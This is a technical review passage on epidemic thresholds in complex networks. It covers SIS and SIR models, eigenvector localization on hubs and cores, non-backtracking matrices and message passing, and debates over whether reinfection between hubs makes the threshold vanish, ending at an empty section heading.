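Liu and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Network localization is unalterable by infections in bursts*, point out that on a star the number of infected nodes in a localized infection grows without limit, as √N, while the infected share shrinks to zero. This corrects the statement by Goltsev and colleagues that a localized infection reaches a finite number of nodes even in an infinite network. The calculation above agrees with Liu and Van Mieghem, giving 2√k(λΛ₁ − 1) infected nodes. The appendix to their paper gives half this coefficient but the same scaling.

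### Hub or core

On random power-law networks with γ above 5/2, the leading eigenvector is concentrated on the largest hub and its neighbours. For γ below 5/2, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano showed in 2015 that it is concentrated on a densely linked group of nodes called the maximum core. Goltsev and colleagues had believed that it covered the whole network. The maximum core is what remains after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than K links to other remaining nodes, using the highest K that leaves any nodes.

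In this range the eigenvector's entries are roughly proportional to degree, so Y ≈ E[k⁴]/(N E[k²]²). With degrees capped at √N, Y falls as N^(−(3−γ)/2), for example as N^(−0.35) at γ = 2.3. The number of core nodes grows as N^((3−γ)/2), and together these nodes hold more than half the weight.

Liu and Van Mieghem give a simple network with such a core. It has m hubs, all linked to one another, and each hub has m leaves of its own. Its largest eigenvalue is m, and the hubs hold m/(m + 1) of the weight. With m = 1,000 the network has about a million nodes, which allows a direct comparison with the earlier examples:

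| Network of about a million nodes | Λ₁ | Y | a | Infected nodes at 5% above 1/Λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has degree 6 | 6 | 0.000001 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 linked hubs with 1,000 leaves each | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Star with 10,000 leaves, negligible weight elsewhere | 100 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 10 |

The linked hubs sustain ten times as many infections as the single hub, but their coefficient is about 2/m, which also shrinks to zero as the network grows.

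Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2017), in *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties*, proposed that Λ₁ is close to the larger of two lower bounds, and that the leading eigenvector is concentrated on the part of the network that gives the larger bound. One bound is √k_max, the eigenvalue of the star formed by the largest hub and its neighbors. The other comes from the maximum core and is roughly the average number of links each core node has to other core nodes, because the nodes in the core have similar degrees.

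On random networks without correlations between neighbouring degrees, the core's internal average degree is close to E[k²]/E[k]. The rule then reduces to the Chung–Lu–Vu formula and its switch at γ = 5/2. But networks that grow by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, have no core denser than the rest. The hub therefore dominates for every γ, even below 5/2. In simulations by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, the SIS threshold on such networks vanished roughly as 1/√k_max for every γ they tried, as the rule implies.

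### Tests on real networks

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested the rule on 109 real networks, from a karate club with 34 members to the blogging site LiveJournal with 5.2 million users. The rule's estimate of Λ₁ was off by 28% on average and by 72% at worst. The Chung–Lu–Vu formula was off by 121% on average and by nearly 27 times the true value at worst. The researchers also simulated SIS on a subset of the networks and compared the measured threshold with the inverse of each estimate. The average error was 37% for the rule and 420% for the Chung–Lu–Vu formula, although they obtained only bounds on the threshold for four large networks.

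Both numbers in the rule are lower bounds, so it can underestimate Λ₁ but not overestimate it. On Zhishi, a network of 372,840 nodes, it gives 356, but the true value is 1,008. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras call the rule a conjecture and name networks where it fails. If each of 100 nodes is linked to each of 10,000 others and there are no other links, the maximum core is the whole network. The rule then gives about 198, but Λ₁ is 1,000.

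The rule is less reliable for predicting where the eigenvector sits. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2018), in *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading*, examined the 38 of these networks whose largest hub lies outside the maximum core. They report that the eigenvector sits on one part or the other in most cases. According to the weights they list, the part with the larger estimated eigenvalue holds more than half the weight in only 17 of the 38 networks. The other part does in 10, and neither does in the remaining 11.

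The prediction works when one estimate is far better than the other. In seven networks, one estimate is more than ten times closer to Λ₁ than the other, and in all seven the eigenvector is concentrated where the rule predicts. DBpedia, a network of 3.9 million nodes extracted from Wikipedia, has Λ₁ = 716, close to the hub estimate of 685 and far from the core estimate of 28. The hub and its neighbours hold 98% of the eigenvector's weight. In a high-energy physics co-authorship network, the core consists of 19 of the 5,835 nodes and holds 99.7% of the weight.

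When the core and hub estimates of Λ₁ are both poor, the eigenvector is often concentrated on a dense cluster that neither describes. In a co-authorship network from condensed-matter physics, for example, Λ₁ is 51, but the core estimate is 29 and the hub estimate only 17. The hub and its neighbours, fewer than 1% of the nodes, nevertheless hold 69% of the eigenvector's weight. Goltsev and colleagues had classified the eigenvector of a version of this network as delocalized because Y was only 0.008. A low Y in a single network is thus weak evidence that an infection will spread widely.

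When links differ in strength, the leading eigenvector can also localize around a strong link instead of a hub. When Goltsev and colleagues weighted the links of the condensed-matter network by how often two people had collaborated, Y rose to 0.34. The eigenvector was then concentrated on two authors whose link was 67 times stronger than average. They had 37 and 28 co-authors, so neither was a large hub.

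### Infection in bursts

To examine whether localization depends on hubs transmitting to their neighbours one at a time, Liu and Van Mieghem analysed a bursty SIS model. In this model, every infected node infects all its neighbours at once at regular intervals of 1/λ, while recovery remains random. Each infected node stays infected between bursts with probability e^(−1/λ). When infection is rare, each burst multiplies the infection's component along the leading eigenvector by Λ₁ + 1. Growth from the bursts and recovery between them balance at the mean-field threshold, λ = 1/ln(Λ₁ + 1).

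Just above this threshold, the infected share right after a burst is again proportional to the relative distance from the threshold. The coefficient is

a_max = 2a(Λ₁ + 1) ln(Λ₁ + 1)/Λ₁,

or about 2a ln Λ₁ when Λ₁ is large. For the star with 10,000 leaves in a network of a million nodes, the factor multiplying a is 9.3. At 1% above the threshold, about 19 nodes are infected on average right after a burst, compared with 2 in ordinary SIS. If the hub is infected when a burst comes, all 10,000 leaves catch the infection, but that happens at fewer than one burst in 500.

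A localized infection stays localized in this model because the bursts multiply the coefficient a by a factor of only order log N, while a shrinks as a power of N. The infected share therefore still goes to zero as N grows. To overcome localization near the threshold, transmission would have to raise that share by a factor that grows as a power of N. Simulations on power-law networks gave coefficients close to the calculated ones, though the averages included only runs in which the infection survived.

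### Activity around a hub and a wider epidemic

The formula for the infected share holds only when λΛ₁ is close to 1. If λ stays fixed while the network grows, λΛ₁ eventually rises far above 1 and the formula no longer applies, which limits what it can show about a vanishing threshold.

At λ = 0.1, a star sustains infection in mean-field theory if it has more than 1/λ² = 100 leaves. In the earlier network of a million nodes, with γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, about 160 nodes have that many links. A network ten times larger has about 1,600 such nodes, which is the same share, so at fixed λ the mean-field equations predict that a small but finite share of the network is infected. Localization makes 1/Λ₁ a poor estimate of where a wide epidemic begins, but it does not show that the threshold stays positive.

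A finite share of nodes can be infected above the threshold even when the coefficient a shrinks to zero. On constantly redrawn networks, the leading eigenvector has entries proportional to degree, so a = E[k]E[k²]/E[k³]. This ratio shrinks to zero for every γ below 4 because E[k³] is infinite. Heterogeneous mean-field theory, which is exact for these networks, still predicts a finite infected share above its threshold. At γ = 3.5 this share grows as the square of the distance from the threshold, so its initial slope is zero. Silva and Ferreira (2020), in *Dissecting localization phenomena of dynamical processes on networks*, confirmed in simulations that activity on redrawn networks is localized at the transition. They found that the few most active nodes determine Y, while the many weakly active ones make up most of the infected share.

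They simulated epidemics on fixed networks, using rare spontaneous infections to keep the epidemic from ending, and calculated Y from how often each node was infected instead of from the eigenvector. At γ = 2.3, the measured pattern matched quenched mean-field theory almost perfectly. At γ = 3.5, on a network of a million nodes, the theory predicted a threshold of 0.0225 with Y = 0.238, nearly all of it from one node. The simulated transition came at 0.0775, where Y was 0.0087. The most active node was about 15 times as active as the next in the theory but 1.8 times as active in the simulation, where many hubs were active by the time the infection took off.

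A single hub behaves much more as Goltsev and colleagues describe. Silva and Ferreira placed a hub with 1,000 links in a random network where every other node had 6. The infection first rose around the hub, when λ was about 0.09, and spread through the rest of the network only when λ reached about 0.20.

Without spontaneous infections, however, the activity around the hub is temporary. In *Metastable localization of diseases in complex networks*, Ferreira, da Costa and colleagues (2016) simulated similar networks of up to a billion nodes, with one hub of up to 150 links. Below the threshold of the surrounding network, the infection lasted much longer around the hub than elsewhere but eventually died out. The hub's influence weakened as λ approached that threshold, the opposite of what quenched mean-field theory predicts.

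Power-law networks differ from this set-up because they have many hubs. The mean-field equations omit correlations between neighbours. Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) say in *Spectral properties and the accuracy of mean-field approaches for epidemics* that these correlations can carry infection from the localized region to the rest of the network. They compared 1/Λ₁ with simulated thresholds on networks of up to 100 million nodes. At γ = 2.3 the two converged. At γ = 3.5 both fell towards zero, but 1/Λ₁ fell faster, so its relative error kept growing.

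Goltsev and colleagues' argument also leaves out reinfection between hubs. If the infection around one hub dies out, another active hub can restart it. As Wei and Wang recount, the 2012 defence of a positive threshold assumed that only directly linked hubs could reinfect each other, and the 2013 reply was that hubs can also do so through chains of ordinary nodes.

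## Message passing: the SIR threshold from the non-backtracking matrix

An SIR infection cannot return to the node it just came from, because that node is still infected or already immune. The adjacency matrix counts walks that backtrack in this way, but message passing excludes them. It therefore uses the non-backtracking matrix, which gives a different threshold.

### From infection rate to transmission probability

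An SIR infection crosses each link at most once. As before, the probability that an infected node transmits along a given link before recovering is

T = λ/(1 + λ).

For λ = 0.25, T is 0.2. If we keep each link with probability T and delete the rest, the outbreak is the cluster of nodes still connected to the first case. This is bond percolation, a standard model in statistical physics. A large outbreak is possible once the remaining links connect a finite share of the network.

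Percolation treats all transmissions as independent, but in SIR a node that stays infected longer tends to transmit along more of its links. This correlation makes a single case less likely to start a large outbreak. It does not change the average number of transmissions, so the threshold stays the same on networks with few short loops.

### The matrix for a small graph

In a network where nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and node 4 is linked only to node 3, each of the four links has two directions, which gives eight directed links. The non-backtracking matrix has a row and a column for each directed link. An entry is 1 if the column's link starts where the row's link ends and does not lead straight back.

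| | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→1 | 1→3 | 3→2 | 2→1 | 3→4 | 4→3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3→1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3→2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3→4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4→3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

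An infection that reaches node 3 from node 2 can go on to node 1 or node 4, so the row for 2→3 has two entries. The row for 3→4 is empty because node 4 has no other neighbour. A long walk can only circle the triangle in one direction or the other, so the number of walks does not grow with their length. The largest eigenvalue, μ₁, is therefore 1. The adjacency matrix of the same graph has Λ₁ = 2.17.

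The matrix is large for real networks, but a smaller one with two rows per node has the same leading eigenvalue. For a file-sharing network with 62,561 nodes and 147,878 links, the smaller matrix has 125,122 rows instead of 295,756.

### Deriving the threshold

Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014), in *Percolation on sparse networks*, derived the threshold for large networks that are locally tree-like, meaning that short loops are rare. In epidemic terms, let q_{j→i} be the probability that node i does not catch the infection from its neighbour j during a large outbreak. Either the link does not transmit, or it would transmit but j escapes infection from all its other neighbours:

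q_{j→i} = 1 − T + T ∏ q_{k→j},

where the product runs over the neighbours k of j other than i. Multiplying the probabilities is justified because, without short loops, these neighbours lie on separate branches. The values q are the "messages". A computer starts from guesses and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Node i then escapes the outbreak with probability ∏ q_{j→i}, taken over all its neighbours.

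If every node has degree 3, all the messages have the same value q, which satisfies q = 1 − T + Tq². The solutions are q = 1, which means no large outbreak, and q = (1 − T)/T, which is below 1 only if T exceeds 0.5. At T = 0.6, q is 2/3, and a large outbreak infects 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70% of the nodes.

On any network, q = 1 for every message is a solution. To find out when a large outbreak becomes possible, write q = 1 − ε with ε small. Products of small terms drop out, leaving

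ε_{j→i} = T Σ ε_{k→j},

again without the term for k = i. This sum is multiplication by the non-backtracking matrix, read against the direction of the links, which does not affect the eigenvalues. Over many rounds of updating, ε grows or shrinks by a factor of Tμ₁ per round. The critical transmission probability is therefore T = 1/μ₁, and since λ = T/(1 − T), the threshold is

λ = 1/(μ₁ − 1).

When every node has degree 3, each directed link has two continuations, so μ₁ = 2 and the SIR threshold is λ = 1. The simulated SIS threshold on these networks is only 0.54. For a ring, μ₁ = 1, so no finite λ can cause a large outbreak, which agrees with the average outbreak of 1 + 2λ nodes calculated earlier.

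### A positive threshold for γ above 3

In the configuration model, μ₁ is the average number of onward links from a node reached along a random link:

μ₁ = E[k²]/E[k] − 1.

Chatterjee and Durrett obtain the same threshold by calculating the expected number of nodes infected m steps from the first case. This number is T E[k] (Tμ₁)^(m−1), which grows with m only if Tμ₁ exceeds 1. The critical transmission probability is therefore E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]), and converting it to an infection rate gives E[k]/(E[k²] − 2E[k]), the exact SIR threshold from the first section.

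This threshold is positive exactly when E[k²] is finite, which for a power law means γ above 3. With γ = 4.5 and a minimum degree of 3, it is about 0.44 for any large network. In the earlier network of a million nodes with γ = 3.5, E[k²]/E[k] is about 7.2, so the SIR threshold is about 0.19. An SIR infection with λ = 0.1 should therefore stay small on this network, whereas quenched mean-field theory predicts that an SIS infection with the same λ would persist.

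Radicchi (2014) checked this in *Predicting percolation thresholds in networks* by simulating percolation on random power-law networks with γ from 2.1 to 100. As the networks grew, the gap between the simulated threshold and 1/μ₁ shrank towards zero for every γ. The gap between the simulated threshold and 1/Λ₁ shrank towards zero only for γ below 3, and otherwise settled at a positive value.

### The star under both matrices

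On a star, a non-backtracking walk stops when it reaches a leaf, because the only link from there leads back to the centre. The longest such walk goes from one leaf through the centre to another and has two links, so the square of the non-backtracking matrix is zero and all the matrix's eigenvalues are 0. With 10,000 leaves, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, Λ₁, is 100, while that of the non-backtracking matrix, μ₁, is still 0.

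The non-backtracking matrix of any network without loops has only zero eigenvalues. Karrer and colleagues conclude that no large cluster can form on such a network unless T equals 1. That holds for large trees whose degrees stay bounded, but not for a star, where an infected centre infects on average a fraction T of the leaves, regardless of their number. On a star, the zero eigenvalue shows only that the chain of infection ends within two steps.

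A hub inside a larger network has little effect on μ₁ unless the hub's degree is extremely large. In a random network of a million nodes with six links each, adding a hub with 1,000 links raises Λ₁ from 6 to about 32, but μ₁ only from 5 to about 5.2. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2020) calculate in *The localization of non-backtracking centrality in networks and its physical consequences* that a single hub matters only if its degree is well above √(N/E[k]), which is about 400 in this example.

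### Accuracy on real networks

Most real networks contain many loops, so an infection can often reach a node by more than one route. Message passing counts these routes separately and overestimates the outbreak, so 1/μ₁ is a lower bound on the critical transmission probability. Karrer and colleagues also prove that μ₁ never exceeds Λ₁, which makes 1/μ₁ at least as good a bound as 1/Λ₁. They compared both with simulated percolation thresholds:

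| Network | 1/Λ₁ | 1/μ₁ | Simulated critical T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average degree 5 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.200 (exact value) |
| Random, four communities | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Electronic circuit | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.465 |
| Gnutella file sharing | 0.0759 | 0.0871 | 0.0967 |
| Internet map | 0.0140 | 0.0155 | 0.0231 |
| Amazon co-purchases | 0.0426 | 0.0562 | 0.097 |

The non-backtracking estimate is exact or nearly exact on the two random networks. It is 10% too low on Gnutella and 42% too low on the Amazon network.

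On 109 real networks, Radicchi found that 1/μ₁ was always the better of the two bounds, but often only slightly higher than 1/Λ₁. In about 40% of the networks, the configuration-model formula E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]) was closer to the simulated threshold than 1/μ₁ was, although it uses only the degrees. But the formula can be too high or too low, so an infection below it may not stay small. The relative error of 1/μ₁ was largest on networks with high thresholds, such as road networks and power grids.

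### Triangles and higher-order matrices

The non-backtracking matrix excludes walks that return immediately to the previous node, but it allows a return after three steps. In a triangle, the walk 1→2→3→1 counts as a new infection of node 1, although in SIR that node is already infected or immune. *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2016) illustrates the resulting error with a ring built from triangles. The ring's true critical probability is 1, but 1/μ₁ is 0.55 and 1/Λ₁ is 0.33.

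Their second-order matrix has a row for each path of two links, i→j→k, and allows it to continue only to a node other than i or j. This excludes the walk around a triangle and gives the correct value of 1 for the triangle ring. On 42 real networks, the second-order estimate was always closer to the simulated threshold than 1/μ₁, but the gain was often small:

| Network | 1/μ₁ | Second order | Simulated critical T |
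|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 0.189 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| Network-science co-authors | 0.115 | 0.129 | 0.386 |
| US power grid | 0.161 | 0.177 | 0.652 |

Matrices of still higher order exclude progressively longer loops. However, once the order is high enough to exclude the longest loop in the network, the leading eigenvalue falls to zero and the predicted threshold becomes infinite, so the estimate must overshoot at some order. On a test network of 50 nodes, the third-order estimate was better than the second, but the fourth and fifth were slightly too high. The matrices also grow rapidly with the order, which makes them impractical for large networks.

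### Localization on dense groups and shared neighbours

Although a single star cannot localize the non-backtracking eigenvector, other small structures can. In a group of c nodes that are all linked to one another, an infection arriving at one node has c − 2 onward links within the group, so the group alone has μ₁ = c − 2. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found a second such structure in n hubs that share the same K neighbours, for which

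μ₁ = √((n − 1)(K − 1)).

Two hubs that share 10,001 neighbours therefore have μ₁ = 100, the same as Λ₁ for a star with 10,000 leaves. A walk can alternate between the hubs through different neighbours without backtracking. An SIR infection cannot keep doing this, because each hub becomes immune after one infection. At T = 0.01, the first hub infects about 100 neighbours, about one of these infects the second hub, and that hub infects about 100 more. The outbreak reaches about 200 nodes, which is negligible in a network of a million.

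Timár, Dorogovtsev and colleagues showed in *Localization of nonbacktracking centrality on dense subgraphs of sparse networks* (2022) that when a finite subgraph lies inside an infinite tree-like network, μ₁ is the larger of the subgraph's leading eigenvalue and that of the surrounding network. If the subgraph's eigenvalue is larger, 1/μ₁ describes the subgraph and underestimates the surrounding network's threshold.

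Random networks with a given degree distribution almost never contain such structures, but real networks often do. Across the 109 networks, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found that 1/μ₁ was usually within 50% of the simulated threshold but in some cases was less than a tenth of it. Most of the large errors occurred in networks where the eigenvector was localized. Percolation in these networks often had two transitions, with a small cluster forming near 1/μ₁ and a much larger one forming only at a higher transmission probability.

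Martin, Rogers and Zanetti (2025), in *Percolation and localisation*, propose predicting the threshold from the largest real eigenvalue whose eigenvector is spread across the network rather than localized. They tested this on a random network of 5,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, plus a core of 25 nodes with an average degree of 8. The leading eigenvalue predicted a critical T of 0.13 and the second predicted 0.25, while simulations gave 0.25 to 0.26. In a co-authorship network of 4,158 physicists, the leading eigenvalue predicted 0.02 (1/μ₁), the fourteenth 0.10 and the nineteenth 0.12, while simulations gave 0.13 to 0.16.

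No fixed rule determines when an eigenvector counts as spread out, and Martin and colleagues leave open which of those two eigenvalues to use. Their proof that the second eigenvalue belongs to the surrounding network requires that network to have an average degree above 81, but in their test it was 4. The method's prediction is also no longer a lower bound on the threshold. On a Gnutella network it predicted 0.12, while the three simulation measures gave 0.05, 0.11 and 0.11.

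### Recurrent-state message passing

Karrer and Newman developed message passing for SIR in *A message passing approach for general epidemic models* (2010) and left an SIS version as an open problem. Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore proposed a message-passing method for models with reinfection in *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks* (2015). They wanted to avoid the "echo chamber" that arises when an approximation treats neighbours as independent. Suppose two linked nodes never recover, and one of them starts infected with probability 0.1. Both should end up infected with probability 0.1, but in the independent-node equations each node's probability keeps raising the other's until both reach 1.

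To prevent this, they define I_{j→i} as the probability that j is infected and caught the infection from a neighbour other than i. Only this part of j's infection can pass to i. When infection is rare, the equation for SIS is

dI_{j→i}/dt = −I_{j→i} + λ Σ I_{k→j},

where the sum leaves out k = i. Its solutions grow at rate λμ₁ − 1 at most, so the predicted threshold is λ = 1/μ₁. On the configuration model this is E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]), the same SIS threshold that Cai and colleagues derived by another route. It too stays positive for γ above 3, which Chatterjee and Durrett's proof rules out.

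The equations leave out return transmissions that can succeed in SIS. If i infects j, an immediate return has no effect because i is still infected. But i may recover before j does, and in SIS j can then reinfect it. At λ = 0.1, a hub with 650 links infects about 59 neighbours during an infection of average length. About half of them are still infected when the hub recovers, and each of these has a one-in-eleven chance of transmitting back before it recovers too. The expected number of return transmissions is therefore between two and three, enough to make reinfection of the hub likely. On a star, where every infection of the centre after the first is a return, the equations predict that SIS always dies out quickly, although the exact process can survive for a long time when λ is well above 1/√k.

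Shrestha and colleagues report that their method was usually more accurate than a pair approximation, except at early times and when recovery was slow. They show results only for small networks, mostly the 34-member karate club, and mostly at infection rates far above the threshold. In one test nearer the threshold, λ was 0.185, between 1/Λ₁ = 0.149 and 1/μ₁ = 0.189, and the infection faded, as their method predicted. This is weak evidence against 1/Λ₁ because 1/Λ₁ is only a lower bound on the exact SIS threshold, and because an infection near the threshold soon dies out by chance on such a small network.

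Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018), in *Relevance of backtracking paths in recurrent-state epidemic spreading on networks*, compared the two predictions on much larger networks. They started each SIS simulation with only the largest hub infected and counted a run as endemic once the infection had reached half the nodes. They took the threshold to be the λ at which the runs that died out before that lasted longest on average. At γ = 2.2, both predictions matched the simulations very well, with 1/μ₁ slightly closer. At γ = 2.8, both predictions and the simulated threshold fell as the networks grew, but 1/Λ₁ matched the simulated rate of decline more closely. At γ = 3.2, 1/μ₁ levelled off while the simulated threshold kept falling, roughly in parallel with 1/Λ₁. An SIS infection can therefore persist below 1/μ₁.

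The two predictions are harder to tell apart on real networks. On the same collection of 109 networks, without the three largest, they were about equally accurate because μ₁ and Λ₁ were nearly equal on most of these networks. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also reran the karate-club test. Far above the threshold, message passing came closer to the average over all runs, including those in which the infection had died out. Quenched mean-field theory matched the runs in which the infection survived, and only those runs describe the persistent state that an SIS threshold concerns.

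They then simulated a modified SIS model in which a node cannot reinfect the neighbour that infected it until a third node has reinfected that neighbour. At γ = 3.2 the infection died out at every λ they tried, and sooner at higher λ. At γ = 2.2 it also died out, but it lasted longer because the dense core offers other routes. The restriction is stricter than the one in the message-passing equations, which allow a persistent infection above 1/μ₁. In the modified model, blocked directions accumulate until nearly every link can transmit only one way. The experiment confirms that return transmissions sustain SIS, but it does not directly test the equations.

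Shrestha and colleagues apply the same method to SIRS. Immune nodes again have a negligible effect when infection is rare, so the predicted threshold is 1/μ₁ for any immunity-loss rate ω. For γ above 3, this implies a positive SIRS threshold, contrary to what He and colleagues proved in 2026.

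## Simulations: how hubs reinfect each other in SIS and not in SIR

When γ is above 3, the largest adjacency eigenvalue predicts a vanishing threshold for both SIS and SIR, while heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts a positive threshold for both. In 2010, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated the two models on the same kind of network. The eigenvalue predicted the SIS threshold better, and heterogeneous mean-field theory predicted the SIR threshold better.

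### SIS and SIR on the same networks

The simulations used configuration-model networks with γ = 4.5 and a minimum degree of 3. The degree of the largest hub varies widely between such networks, so averaging over many of them would mix networks above their threshold with others below it. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras therefore fixed the largest degree at its average for each network size. On networks of a million nodes at λ = 0.1, the infected share rose as they increased the largest degree from 100 to 600, so the choice of largest degree affects the result.

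Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated SIS on networks of 1,000 to 10 million nodes at seven infection rates λ between 0.03 and 0.20, all below the heterogeneous mean-field threshold of about 0.23. The curves of infected share against network size bent upwards. If the true threshold were positive, the infected share at rates below it would keep falling towards zero as the networks grew. They took the upward bend as evidence that a large enough network sustains the infection at any λ.

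The evidence is weakest at the two lowest rates, λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.03. By the mean-field estimate, a hub needs 1/λ² links to sustain infection, which is 400 at λ = 0.05 and about 1,100 at λ = 0.03, but the largest hub in the biggest networks had only about 310. At λ = 0.03, the curve shows only that a surviving infection has at least one infected node.

The SIR simulations started each outbreak from one random node and recorded its final size on networks of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million nodes. The eigenvalue formula, 1/√k_max, predicted thresholds of 0.112, 0.080 and 0.057. The threshold should have halved between the smallest and largest networks, but it stayed roughly constant, much nearer to the heterogeneous mean-field value of 0.31. This result comes from comparing the final-size curves with the two predictions, so the threshold is only approximate. The exact value for continuous-time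 SIR is about 0.44, which is even further from the eigenvalue predictions.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also tested whether an SIS infection spreads beyond the hub's neighbourhood at γ = 3.5. They compared whole networks with isolated stars whose centres had the same degree as the largest hub, at λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. When the hub had fewer than 1/λ² links, about as many nodes were infected in the network as in the star. With larger hubs, the number infected in the star grew in proportion to k_max. The number in the network grew as k_max^2.5, which is proportional to N, so the infection reached a fixed share of the network.

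They conjectured that the difference between SIS and SIR extends to other epidemic models. Models in which an infection can persist would have a zero threshold on every infinite network of this type, and models in which it must die out would have a positive threshold when γ exceeds 3.

### Reinfection around one hub

In SIS, the neighbours a hub infected can reinfect it after it recovers. In the supplement to *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras estimate how long it takes until all these neighbours recover without reinfecting the hub. They divide the process into cycles, each with one infection of the hub and one susceptible period.

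The probability that a given neighbour is infected at the moment the hub recovers is

p = λ/(2 + λ).

For simplicity, they use the same p for the probability that an infected neighbour transmits back. Each of the k neighbours then returns the infection with probability p², and the hub escapes all of them with probability (1 − p²)^k. A cycle lasts two units of time on average, so the infection around the hub survives for about

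2/(1 − p²)^k ≈ 2e^(λ²k/4),

where the second form holds for small λ. At λ = 0.1, doubling the hub's links from 2,000 to 4,000 lengthens the survival time from about 190 units to about 17,600.

Simulations on stars with up to 1,000 leaves confirmed that survival time grows exponentially, but the constant in the exponent is uncertain. Other estimates of the exponent are λ²k instead of λ²k/4. *Targeted Immunisation Thresholds for the Contact Process on Power-Law Trees* (2023) gives the rigorous result that survival time is exponential in λ²k, up to an unspecified constant in the exponent.

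An SIR hub can infect its neighbors, but they cannot reinfect it once it recovers. A larger hub causes more infections during its one infectious period but does not keep the infection alive for longer.

### The objection that separate hubs die out

In *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks*, Lee, Shim and Noh base their objection on the fact that the infection around a single hub eventually ends by chance, which the mean-field equations leave out. Once a hub and all its neighbours have recovered, only an infection from elsewhere can restart it. If the hubs are far apart, the infection around each one dies out separately, and the total number of infections falls to zero, though very slowly. In their view, an epidemic lasts only when λ is high enough for the infected regions around the hubs to overlap.

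They proposed a test, called degree-ordered percolation, for whether hubs are close enough to reinfect each other. It activates nodes in order of degree, starting with the largest hub, until the active nodes form a connected cluster that covers a finite share of the network. If an arbitrarily small share of active nodes is enough, the hubs are linked to one another and the SIS threshold should be zero. Otherwise it should be positive.

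On random power-law networks, the result depends on γ. If only nodes with at least k_a links are active, the average number of links from one active node to others is proportional to k_a^(3−γ). As k_a rises, this number grows when γ is below 3, so the largest hubs are densely linked, but shrinks towards zero when γ is above 3, so they are seldom neighbours. Lee and colleagues concluded that the threshold could be positive for γ above 3, as Goltsev and colleagues had argued from the localized eigenvector.

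Their simulations compared two artificial networks with the same degree exponent, about 3.58. Both grow from a single link. In the first, the (3,3)-flower, each step replaces every link with two parallel paths of three links, so the hubs move further apart as their degrees grow. In the second, the (1,5)-flower, one of the two paths is a direct link and the other has five links, so linked nodes stay linked. The SIS threshold settled at about 0.65 on the first network and approached zero on the second. The degree distribution alone therefore does not determine whether the threshold vanishes.

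### Reinfection over long distances

Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras replied in 2013 that hubs can reinfect each other without being neighbours, a point they credited to Chatterjee and Durrett. Any one chain of infections is unlikely to get from one hub to another through the ordinary nodes between them, but an active hub can start many chains before the infection around it dies out.

Their theory describes a hub and its neighbours as a single unit, which recovers only when all of them are susceptible at the same time. It needs two quantities. The first is the unit's lifetime, which is the exponential survival time calculated above. The second is the average time an active hub takes to infect another hub d links away. The infection sets out along a path at rate λ, and each of the d − 1 nodes on the way transmits it before recovering with probability λ/(1 + λ). The average time is therefore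 about

(1/λ)(1 + 1/λ)^(d−1).

In a random network, the average distance between two hubs with k links each is

d = 1 + ln(N E[k]/k²) / ln κ,

where κ is the configuration-model value of μ₁, E[k²]/E[k] − 1. Applying both formulas at λ = 0.1 to networks with γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3 gives:

| Nodes | Links of the largest hub | Distance between two hubs of that size | Lifetime of the infection around the hub | Time to infect the other hub |
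|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 643 | 2.3 | 9 | 220 |
| 10 million | 1,763 | 2.4 | 110 | 300 |
| 100 million | 4,633 | 2.6 | 74,000 | 470 |

In the two smaller networks, the infection around one hub usually dies out before it reaches the other. In the largest, it lasts long enough to infect the other hub more than a hundred times. These estimates are conservative because they include only one pair of hubs and one path between them.

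However small λ is, the lifetime exceeds the time to infect another hub once the network is large enough. Distances grow as log N, so that time grows as a power of N, while the lifetime grows exponentially with k_max, which is itself a power of N. The argument requires only that k_max grows faster than log N, which holds for every degree distribution that decays more slowly than an exponential. This condition does not hold for Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose threshold is positive.

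The argument also explains why the (3,3)-flower has a positive threshold. Distances in that network grow as N^0.61 and the largest degree only as N^0.39, so the time to infect another hub increases faster than the hub's lifetime. Lee and colleagues' simulations of the flower were sound, but distances in random power-law networks are much shorter.

Boguñá and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on the true threshold, since real networks have more paths than they counted. But their 2013 calculation includes only reinfection between nodes at the average distance. When Wei and Wang included nodes at every distance, the same equations gave a threshold well below the simulated one. The equations therefore overestimate some of the reinfection, and Wei and Wang do not explain the discrepancy. In their revised theory, the threshold still vanishes for γ above 3, but more slowly than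 1/√k_max.

### Measuring how long infections last

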